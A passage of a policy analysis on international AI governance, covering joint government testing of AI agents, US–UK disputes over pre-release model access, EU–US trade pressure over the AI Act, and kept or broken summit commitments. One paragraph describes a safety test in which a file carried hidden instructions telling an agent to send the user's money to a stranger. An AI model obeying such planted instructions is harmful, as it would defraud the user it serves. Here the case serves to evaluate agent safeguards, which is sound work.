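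Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found three published joint testing exercises (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). The United States, Britain and Singapore ran a pilot in 2024 on an open model from Meta. Nine members then tested safeguards in different languages (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The same nine later tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The United States was the only member absent from the language and agent exercises, although the agent exercise used an American version of a set of hacking tasks.

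*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent exercise. In the part Singapore led, testers gave two AI models tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger model passed an average of about 46 percent of the tasks and the smaller one about 23 percent. In the earlier language exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best scores reached about 99 percent.

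These figures do not measure how often the agents did harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by not managing to use its tools. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, and treat the comparison with the language exercise as only a rough indication. They were mainly interested in the testing method, and their results on it are discouraging for anyone hoping to accept foreign test reports soon. Two other AI models marked the agents' behaviour. One disagreed with the human markers in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. The disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the AI markers were usually more lenient than people. Human markers sometimes disagreed with each other too.

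Before accepting another country's report, a regulator would want to know whether two institutes that test the same model separately get the same result. The Singapore-led part could not show this, because Singapore ran the main tests for everyone while the others translated tasks and checked answers. The British-led cybersecurity part came closer, because Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the same two sets of hacking tasks on two open models. They started from an agreed configuration, then varied settings such as the agent's tools and the amount of text it could process to see which ones changed the results.

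Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, and translated and marked answers in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in any exercise. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented model runs either, so money alone does not explain the division of work. The two countries may have chosen their roles, and the published reports may leave things out. But a government that has never run the tests would have to take the results on trust, even if it contributed in other ways.

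In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records agreement that evaluators should set clear objectives, make their tests repeatable and state their uncertainty. The members had not agreed on how flexible a common template for test reports should be, and regulators would need to settle this before routinely accepting one another's reports. The network finished its first guidance for evaluators in July 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best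 practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says it complements an American government document on the same subject.

### The American role now

The United States is still listed as a member of the network, but its testing has become more national. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but did not release the document or the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Without those details, other governments cannot judge whether the US tests are as good as their own.

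The American testing institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still works with industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the institute to measure how much models help with knowledge that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a less reliable account on the news aggregator HeadTopics, claims that the institute has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its own assessments.

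In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official as saying that the developers are "American companies" and that the government wanted to secure US systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, while OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra before release. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, though the British government played down its effect.

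A review that only delays British tests does limited damage, and a government has good reason to fix its own systems before others learn how to attack them. But although Britain has the best-funded government testing institute in the world, its access to American models depends on companies' goodwill and Washington's consent. If the delays grew or became refusals, Britain would have to rely on American results it could not check.

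The United States is also discussing AI tests with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out ways to share methods of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Sharing methods would not oblige either government to accept the other's results.

### What losing recognition costs

Switzerland's agreement with the EU shows how a recognition agreement can fail even if neither side cancels it. It came into force in 2002. It covers 20 product sectors and about three-quarters of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, according to *The MRA between Switzerland and the EU* from SECO, the Swiss economic ministry. Whenever the rules in a sector change, a joint committee has to update the agreement's chapter on that sector. The committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) amended the medical-devices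 chapter and several others.

 

New EU rules on medical devices took effect on 26 May 2021. The EU had made further updates to its mutual recognition agreement with Switzerland conditional on progress towards a wider agreement on Swiss participation in its single market, and Switzerland abandoned talks on that wider agreement the same day. The EU-Swiss mutual recognition committee did not update the chapter on medical devices, so Swiss manufacturers immediately lost their easy access to the EU market. They had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products, and Switzerland's only assessment body for medical devices could no longer certify for the European market. Swiss Medtech, the industry association, estimated the initial cost at 114 million francs, about 2 percent of the industry's exports to the EU, and the later annual cost at 75 million, about 1.4 percent.

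Exports continued, so the loss worked like a modest tax, which fell hardest on small manufacturers because they had fewer sales to spread the cost over. Switzerland went on accepting European certificates, but its own new requirements for importers raised fears of shortages, and in 2022 its parliament voted to allow devices approved outside Europe, such as in the United States. In December 2024, Switzerland and the EU agreed on a package that would update the agreement once they ratify it. An AI chapter would face the same pressure, probably more often, because AI rules and standards change faster than those for most products.

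Courts can also end recognition against the wishes of both governments. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and the Commission can decide that a country's protection is good enough. In 2000 it accepted an arrangement called Safe Harbour, under which American companies promised to follow European privacy principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, challenged Facebook's transfers. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decision because American law gave the authorities broad access to the data and gave Europeans no effective legal remedy.

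The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, nine months later. The court struck it down in July 2020 for similar reasons and allowed no transition period, although more than 5,000 companies were using it. Most switched to Commission-approved standard contracts, but then had to assess for themselves whether American law undermined the contracts. Large companies could pay lawyers to do this, but in 2023 Ireland's data-protection authority still fined Meta €1.2 billion over transfers made under such contracts.

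The present arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023, after President Biden limited surveillance by executive order and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. Because the American safeguards rest largely on an executive order, a president can revoke them without Congress. President Trump has already removed the Democratic members of a privacy oversight board that the Commission had relied on. A European decision to accept American AI tests would have the same weakness if the tests depended on a voluntary framework.

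### How much AI rules depend on recognition

The AI rules that the EU enforces today barely depend on whether countries accept each other's tests and certificates. Developers of general-purpose models need no certificate, and the AI Office judges their conduct itself. Once the high-risk rules take effect, most providers of stand-alone systems will assess themselves. Recognition of foreign assessments will matter most for AI inside products such as scanners and machines. If governments don't agree on it, exporters will have to pay for a second assessment. Judging by the Swiss figures, most could probably afford it.

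Plans for future rules would require much more. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a "single set of global principles and standards", which President Trump dismissed as a "globalist scheme". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes accrediting independent evaluators, because safety claims still come from companies or evaluators they choose. Foreign regulators could then recognise that accreditation. An agreement between the United States and China to limit dangerous systems would go further, since each country would have to rely on tests or inspections in the other's territory.

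A Swiss manufacturer can pay a laboratory in Germany to test a device a second time, but a government that distrusts a foreign test of an unreleased AI model cannot repeat it unless the developer, and perhaps the developer's government, allows access.

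## Can the EU enforce its AI rules if the United States retaliates?

The EU can enforce the AI Act without US consent, but the United States can penalize it for doing so. Since February 2025 the United States has responded to European digital rules with tariff threats, a list of European companies it might restrict, and visa bans. By early December 2026 it had not imposed a tariff on the EU over a digital rule or cited the AI Act as the reason for any measure. But the Commission would have to decide whether to fine an American AI developer while trying to protect European exporters from American tariffs, and it cannot easily separate the two.

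### Pressure from February 2025 to November 2026

On 21 February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum against what he called overseas extortion of American companies. He told the US Trade Representative (USTR), the official in charge of trade policy, to consider reopening inquiries into digital services taxes, which several European countries charge on the revenue of large online companies. The White House also criticised the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors, and its Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes platforms deal with illegal and harmful content.

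In July 2025 Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent. In a joint statement the following month, both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", which they did not define. The EU also promised not to introduce network usage fees, which telecom companies would charge large online services for carrying their traffic. The statement did not mention the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act. Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs on countries with digital taxes and regulations that he said give "a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies" (quoted in ITIF, 2026).

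In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the DSA. Eleven days later USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in response to the EU's rules on digital commerce. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists DHL, SAP, Amadeus, Capgemini, Publicis and the French AI developer Mistral among the companies USTR named. Washington Examiner's *Looking back on Trump’s crusade against tech regulations abroad* adds Spotify. A week after the threat, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner it blamed for the DSA. The other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

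In 2026 the two sides began to discuss the rules themselves. In April, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues, 2026), another ITIF publication. A German report in June, *EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* (2026), described plans for Commission vice-president Virkkunen to hold a dialogue with Washington about EU cases against American companies.

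On 26 June, a day after the EU ratified the Turnberry deal, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on countries with digital services taxes (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes a narrower threat, against EU countries planning new taxes. Either way, the threat concerned taxes, not AI. Three days later, EU officials began talks in Washington about whether to set up a regular technology dialogue. The agenda covered AI, cybersecurity, chips, digital trade and online child safety, according to the Armenian news site Mitk.am's *Բրյուսելը հակադարձում է Թրամփի տեխնոլոգիական սպառնալիքներին* (2026).

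In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. Twenty-five members of Congress had just asked Trump to act against European technology rules (Foo, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, 2026). On 24 July he announced an inquiry into the EU under Section 301, the law that lets USTR penalise foreign trade practices (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). Four months later, USTR had apparently not opened it. On 22 November Politico reported that USTR was preparing inquiries into digital rules in the EU, South Korea and Australia, according to SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*. On 28 November an opinion article in Townhall, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging Trump to formally begin an inquiry.

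The tariffs that USTR proposed on 25 November had another purpose, which was to help rebuild under Section 301 the Trump emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down in February. His administration had already placed duties of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 trading partners in July for not keeping out goods made with forced labour, according to The Straits Times' *US ready to impose tariffs on China, EU and others*. The November proposal covers 14 economies that USTR accuses of supporting excess factory capacity. For the EU, National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) lists findings on cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals and a rate of up to 15 percent. Ordinary customs duties and existing Section 301 tariffs count towards that rate, so the proposal would largely restore the Turnberry ceiling on a new legal basis.

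### Did any measure target the AI Act?

No tariff, visa ban or formal inquiry has targeted the AI Act itself. The most recent entries in a May 2026 version of USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* concerned forced labour, excess capacity, South Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang, China's trade promises and several Brazilian policies. The Brazilian inquiry covered digital trade, so the United States has used the procedure against another country's digital rules.

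American officials have lobbied against parts of the AI Act. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the code in July with its safety chapter included. The December 2025 threat against Mistral could have hurt one of Europe's leading AI developers, but it concerned rules on digital commerce. The State Department based Breton's visa ban on the DSA, though he had also overseen the AI Act as a commissioner.

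This record gives only limited reassurance, because the Commission has not yet fined any model provider. The strongest American reactions to the DSA and the DMA came after fines, so a fine on an American AI developer would be the first real test of enforcement.

### The American case against the Act

The best American argument is that the EU's AI rules, even if neutral on paper, place most of their costs on American companies. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) reports that American chatbots account for more than 95 percent of chatbot traffic in Europe and Chinese ones for 0.03 percent. The paper was written for ITIF, which receives money from technology companies. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the Act's threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European.

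Fines based on worldwide turnover add to this, because a company with large businesses outside AI risks a bigger fine for the same breach. Microsoft earned $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while Nagrath puts its AI business at about $13 billion a year. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would be about $8.5 billion, nearly two-thirds of that AI revenue. The AI figure is from January 2025, so the comparison is somewhat dated. Nagrath also emphasises the Act's 7 percent ceiling, which applies to banned uses of AI and not to the duties of model providers.

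Greer told Congress in April 2026 that he did not want other countries to use American companies as "cash cows", according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative*. Some European politicians have made this complaint easier to believe. Townhall quotes France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, describing a possible Google fine of about $5 billion as "a new revenue stream" that could reduce member states' payments to the EU budget.

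Another objection is that the EU is exceeding its jurisdiction. Thayer (2026) invokes comity, the respect that states owe one another's laws, against the DMA and the DSA in *Why Trump's Tech Defense in the EU Is an 'America First' Policy*. In September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to support X's challenge to its DSA fine in an EU court. Lee quotes an American official in *US government seeks to join Elon Musk in challenge against EU's fine* who accused the Commission of trying to reach companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". This complaint is stronger for AI than for social media, because the Commission can demand access to a model's source code and weights. If the weights of a model that can carry out cyberattacks leaked from a European inspector's computer, Americans would be in danger too, and they have no vote on how the Commission protects the weights.

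Nagrath also argues that large fines would leave American companies with less money to compete with China. Chinese developers have few European customers, so they spend less on compliance and can expand in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia instead.

### The European reply

As the Washington talks began, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU and its members have a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their own territory. He also promised a quick and decisive response to unilateral measures, according to Mitk.am. American companies that sell in Europe accept European product rules, as European carmakers accept American ones.

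The Commission says its laws do not discriminate by nationality. The systemic-risk threshold depends on computing power, and the European developer above it has the same duties as the seven American ones. Chinese companies are not entirely exempt either. RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), although hostile to Brussels, notes that Chinese-owned TikTok received European data-protection fines of €345 million and €530 million. The DMA also covers TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

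Virkkunen argued in September that the EU and American systems differ less than the dispute suggests, because American courts often impose on companies what Europe requires by law. In AFP's *Régulation de la tech* (2026), she said that American states have hundreds of AI rules, while the AI Act gives companies one set for the whole EU market. This is a good response to concerns about compliance costs, but a developer that sells in both markets has to follow both systems.

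Washington also can't easily make the jurisdiction argument consistently, because it, like the EU, regulates what companies do abroad when it thinks the matter is important enough. American export controls apply to some foreign-made goods that contain or depend on American technology. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* that in June 2026 American authorities made Anthropic block access to its latest models.

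The evidence supports the American claim that the Act's burden falls mostly on American companies, but not the claim that the EU wrote it for that purpose. The argument about China is weaker, because Nagrath puts no figure on compliance costs, and the leading American developers already do much of what the code requires. The danger of leaked weights deserves more attention, and the two governments could reduce it without changing the Act by agreeing on secure testing sites.

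### How Section 301 works

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 covers foreign practices that burden or restrict American commerce and are "unjustifiable" (meaning that they violate American legal rights), "discriminatory" or "unreasonable". An unreasonable practice need not break any international rule, so the US Trade Representative could act against the AI Act without showing that the EU had broken an agreement.

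USTR opens a Section 301 inquiry after a petition or on its own initiative, asks the foreign government for consultations and invites public comments. It must normally finish within 12 months, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's guide *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Regarding Excess Capacity in Manufacturing Sectors*. It can then impose tariffs, restrict foreign services, charge fees on them or negotiate a settlement. Broadbent and colleagues recommend settling the DMA dispute through talks and keeping Section 301 as a last resort.

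Since the Supreme Court's ruling, this procedure has given the EU some warning. The excess-capacity inquiry began on 11 March 2026, and hearings on the proposed tariffs start on 25 January 2027. The law firm Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026) notes that USTR has set no date for the tariffs to take effect. If USTR opened an inquiry into the AI Act in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, tariffs could not take effect before about November 2027.

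The November proposal may give USTR a faster way to retaliate, because it includes an alternative tariff rate of 20 percent for the EU if Washington is dissatisfied with consultations or existing commitments. American officials could claim that enforcing the AI Act violated the Turnberry promise on digital barriers. Using the tariff this way would be legally risky, because it is supposed to remedy excess factory capacity, and American importers could challenge it in court.

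US penalties have varied widely in past cases. In 2020 USTR answered France's digital services tax by announcing a 25 percent tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods such as handbags and cosmetics, which would have raised about $325 million a year. It suspended the tariff before anyone paid it, and France kept the tax. The Section 301 tariffs from Trump's first term cover $370 billion of Chinese imports and are still in place.

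### A fine compared with a tariff

The maximum fine for a model provider with a turnover of €100 billion is €3 billion. EU countries exported about €532 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. An extra tariff of 10 percentage points on all these goods would raise about €53 billion a year if trade volumes did not change.

The comparison overstates the threat, because American importers pay the tariff and pass much of it on to their customers. Amiti, Redding and Weinstein found in 2019 that American buyers had borne almost the whole cost of the 2018 tariffs. Suppose instead that European exporters cut their prices by 2 percent to keep customers, still sell 12 percent less by volume, and earn 10 percent profit on sales. They would lose about €9 billion through lower prices and €6 billion in profit on lost sales, or roughly €16 billion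 in total before the two figures are rounded.

| Event | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine on a company with €100 billion turnover | 3% of €100 billion | €3 billion, once |
| Extra 10-point tariff, volumes unchanged | 10% of €532 billion | €53 billion a year |
| Loss to EU exporters from that tariff, on the assumptions above | 2% price cut, 12% lower volumes, 10% profit margin | About €16 billion a year |
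| Move from the 15% rate to the 20% alternative, volumes unchanged and before exemptions | 5% of €532 billion | €27 billion a year |

The EU should also count only the tariffs that enforcement would cause. If a fine raises the chance of the 10-point tariff by 10 percentage points, the expected loss to exporters is about €1.6 billion for each year the tariff would last. Enforcement is worthwhile if the EU values the company's compliance and the effect on other companies at more than that. If Washington would impose the tariff anyway, exporters would face it even if the EU dropped the case. A government that sees the EU drop one case may also expect it to drop the next.

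Political incentives favour caution more than these numbers do. German car companies and Irish drug exporters would lose money immediately and would know the cause. The benefits of safer AI are spread across 450 million people, most of whom would never notice that an accident had been prevented.

### What the EU can do in return

The EU wrote its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, for this kind of dispute. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. A US threat to impose tariffs unless the Commission dropped an AI Act case would fit the definition well. A visa ban on a former commissioner probably would not, because it does not affect trade or investment.

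The Commission has up to four months to examine a case of possible coercion. The member states then normally have eight weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists. This requires the votes of 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. If they find coercion, the EU must next try to negotiate. If that fails, it can impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, exclude companies from public contracts or suspend intellectual property rights. The response may not exceed the harm to the EU.

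The option of restricting American services matters because the United States sold Europeans about €148 billion more in services than it bought from them in 2024. But European governments and companies rely on American cloud computing and AI, so cutting off those services would also hurt Europe. Germany and Italy together have almost a third of the EU's population and could block a decision with the support of a few smaller countries.

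The EU has not used the instrument in any of the disputes described here. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, and French President Emmanuel Macron called on the EU to use the instrument. Trump withdrew the threat within days, before the EU had decided anything. The prospect of European retaliation may have contributed, but falling financial markets and talks within NATO are also plausible explanations.

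The EU could also complain to the World Trade Organization, because American tariffs above the rates Washington has promised there are normally unlawful. A panel would hear the case, and the losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body. That body needs three members to hear an appeal but has had none since November 2020, because the United States has blocked new appointments. Successive American administrations argued that its members had exceeded their powers and created obligations that governments never accepted.

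A government that loses a World Trade Organization (WTO) case can appeal to a body that has no judges. The panel's ruling then has no legal effect, and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate. In 2020 a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke trade rules, but the United States appealed, so the ruling never took effect. The EU amended its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate after winning at the panel stage if the other side blocks the case with such an appeal. It would still have to wait for the panel's ruling, which often takes more than a year. The United States could also have asked a panel whether EU digital rules discriminate against its companies, but it has not brought such a case against the Digital Markets Act or the AI Act.

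### Did American pressure change the law?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. The amendments took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI in regulated products. Critics have called this a concession to Trump.

The late technical standards are reason enough for some delay, but they do not explain why the Commission changed its position so quickly. The standards were already late in July 2025, when more than 40 European business leaders, including the heads of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause and the Commission refused within a day.

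Worries about competitiveness predated Trump's second term. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the Commission that the EU's rules were holding back its technology companies. A year later he called for a pause in the rules on high-risk AI. European manufacturers had strong reasons to want a pause, because those rules affect machinery, medical devices and other products they make.

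There is some evidence of American influence too. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that an EU official had said Brussels was "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered lower steel tariffs in return for looser digital rules, but he did so days after the Commission had published its proposal, so the offer cannot have prompted it.

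The contents of the Omnibus are better evidence of what caused the delay than its timing is. Washington had lobbied against the code for general-purpose models, the area where American companies are most dominant. If American pressure had been the main cause, the EU would probably have weakened the duties on model providers. Instead, it left the main duties in place, began enforcing them on schedule and gave the AI Office more power over systems that companies build on their own models. The delay did help American suppliers of high-risk systems, including Palantir, whose software several European police forces use. The most likely explanation is that late standards and European industry caused the delay, while American pressure made it easier to accept.

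Similarly, the EU narrowed its laws on human rights and environmental standards in supply chains under pressure from businesses, and the United States complained that the changes did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). In that case the American demand also appeared in the Turnberry statement, which makes US influence easier to see.

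American threats have had clearer results in Canada, which cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The United States takes about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports, but only about a fifth of what the EU exports outside the bloc. In November 2026 Spain, Denmark, Italy and France still supported a digital tax despite the threat of 100 percent tariffs, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. An EU-wide tax needs every member state's agreement, so Washington only has to persuade one reluctant government to block it. By contrast, the Commission can impose a fine under the AI Act without a vote of the member states.

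### Did it change enforcement?

Pressure can affect how hard regulators try even if the law stays the same. Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law, argues in an interview (*Alberto Alemanno*, 2026) that Trump's return had an immediate "chilling effect" on the departments that enforce the digital laws. He thinks the Commission has deliberately delayed a major decision on Google.

The Commission has nevertheless kept fining American companies. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, two months after Trump's memorandum. It fined Google in July 2026, less than a month after the 100 percent tariff threat. The fines were small for companies of this size. Google's was less than half a percent of its parent company's yearly revenue, while the DMA allows up to 10 percent. American pressure may have kept the fines low, but the Commission also had few precedents for calculating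 them, and nobody outside the Commission can tell how much each reason mattered.

The visa bans are the only penalties the United States has imposed over European digital rules. They do not restrict EU trade, but an official deciding whether to sign a fine might consider how it would affect their future travel to the United States.

The American midterm elections in November 2026 could make it easier or harder for the EU to enforce its AI rules. Alemanno thinks the Democrats' victory weakened Trump's ability to put pressure on Brussels and may encourage the Commission to enforce its rules more fully. Townhall, by contrast, argues that a president facing a hostile Congress should turn to trade measures that need no legislation. Section 301 allows him to impose such measures, and he can veto attempts to overturn the tariffs.

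In September Virkkunen said that the EU would keep applying its AI rules despite American opposition to international regulation, according to Mitk.am. The Commission may soon have to act on that promise. If it opens the expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, USTR will still be considering the proposed tariffs, on which it accepts comments until 5 January. Opening a case would not itself impose a fine, so the Commission could see how Washington reacts before deciding whether to impose one.

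## Have the AI summit commitments been kept?

Commitments made at the international AI summits are political, so a government or company that ignores them faces no legal penalty. By contrast, the European Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act. Most of the governments' promises are so vague that they are hard to break, but the promises AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit are specific enough to test.

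### What governments promised

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories warned about misuse of the most capable models and loss of control over them, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to study these risks together, develop policies based on them and meet again in 2024 (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

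The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration met again, as they had promised. Their promise on policy is almost impossible to break, because they accepted that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". The EU passed the AI Act and President Trump revoked the main American order on AI, yet the EU and the US can both claim to have followed the declaration.

Ten of these countries and the EU, but not China, also joined AI companies in a statement on safety testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, and Politico reported the following April that three of them had not yet done so. By the end of 2024, the British and American testing institutes had examined models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so the developers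 were willing to give access but did so late.

Governments made their most specific promise in Seoul in May 2024, when ministers from 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A threshold would mark the point at which a model became too dangerous without precautions, for example because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The day before, the leaders of ten countries and the EU had endorsed a general text on cooperation (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). China took part in the ministers' talks but endorsed neither text.

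The ministers planned to work on proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and only "notes" the voluntary commitments from Seoul. The New Delhi declaration a year later contains no thresholds either. This is the clearest case of governments failing to keep a summit promise.

The Paris statement went well beyond safety to cover jobs, energy use and poorer countries' access to AI. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain refused. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that a British spokesperson said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security.

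The Law Gazette noted that Washington gave no official reason for refusing to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in The Times that the United States had wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text omits existential risk but mentions the other two. It also refers to gender equality and linguistic diversity, which the Trump administration probably disliked.

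A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. News reports gave different totals because governments kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February 2026, the same total of 88 as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 90 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

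Governments make no specific promises in the declaration. They "take note" of several projects, such as a charter on wider access to AI and a shared collection of testing tools. The word "voluntary" appears ten times.

| Summit | Who endorsed it | United States | China | Most specific promise by governments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Meet again in 2024 | Kept |
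| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 countries (ministers) | Yes | No | Develop shared thresholds for severe risks | Not kept at the next two summits |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Start a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Kept, as the UN created both in August 2025 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | None | Nothing to check |

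Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate to help shape the summit and bring in participants.

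### Did more signatures come with weaker promises?

The New Delhi Declaration has the most signatories and the fewest commitments. The word "risk" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi text. Word counts are a crude measure, but the promises also became weaker. The Seoul summit had fewer signatories than Bletchley and produced a more specific promise.

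Four summits are not enough to prove that attracting more countries weakens a text, and there are other explanations. India wanted a summit about economic development, and many of the countries that joined in New Delhi have no advanced AI industry to regulate. They may care more about access to AI than about testing it. American policy also changed between Seoul and Paris. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

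The declaration's contents suggest that American objections still mattered. It does not mention the United Nations, human rights, gender equality or existential risk, and it discusses energy use in terms of efficiency, not environmental harm. On the day the summit was due to end, Kratsios said his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. The United States then endorsed the text. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that he also described some regulatory frameworks as a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national policy.

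The economist Abdel-Hameed Nawar argues in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that Washington accepts voluntary coordination but refuses anything that could lead to supranational limits. This explanation fits New Delhi well but is less convincing for Paris, because the Paris statement was not binding either. The strongest evidence for his view is that the Paris signatories supported new UN bodies on AI, which could later have made their own rules.

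Britain's behaviour is harder to explain. If it refused to sign in Paris because the text was unclear and weak on security, it had more reason to refuse in New Delhi, yet it signed. It may have wanted to stay close to the United States, which made the same choice as Britain at all four summits. Or it may have objected to vague promises about global governance, which the New Delhi text hardly made.

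Weakening a text to win a major power's support is worthwhile only if the text still changes what somebody does. The New Delhi Declaration did not require the governments that endorsed it to change anything, so American and Chinese support added little protection against dangerous AI. The declaration may do more for access if the voluntary projects give poorer countries computing power, tools or training.

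### What AI companies promised in Seoul

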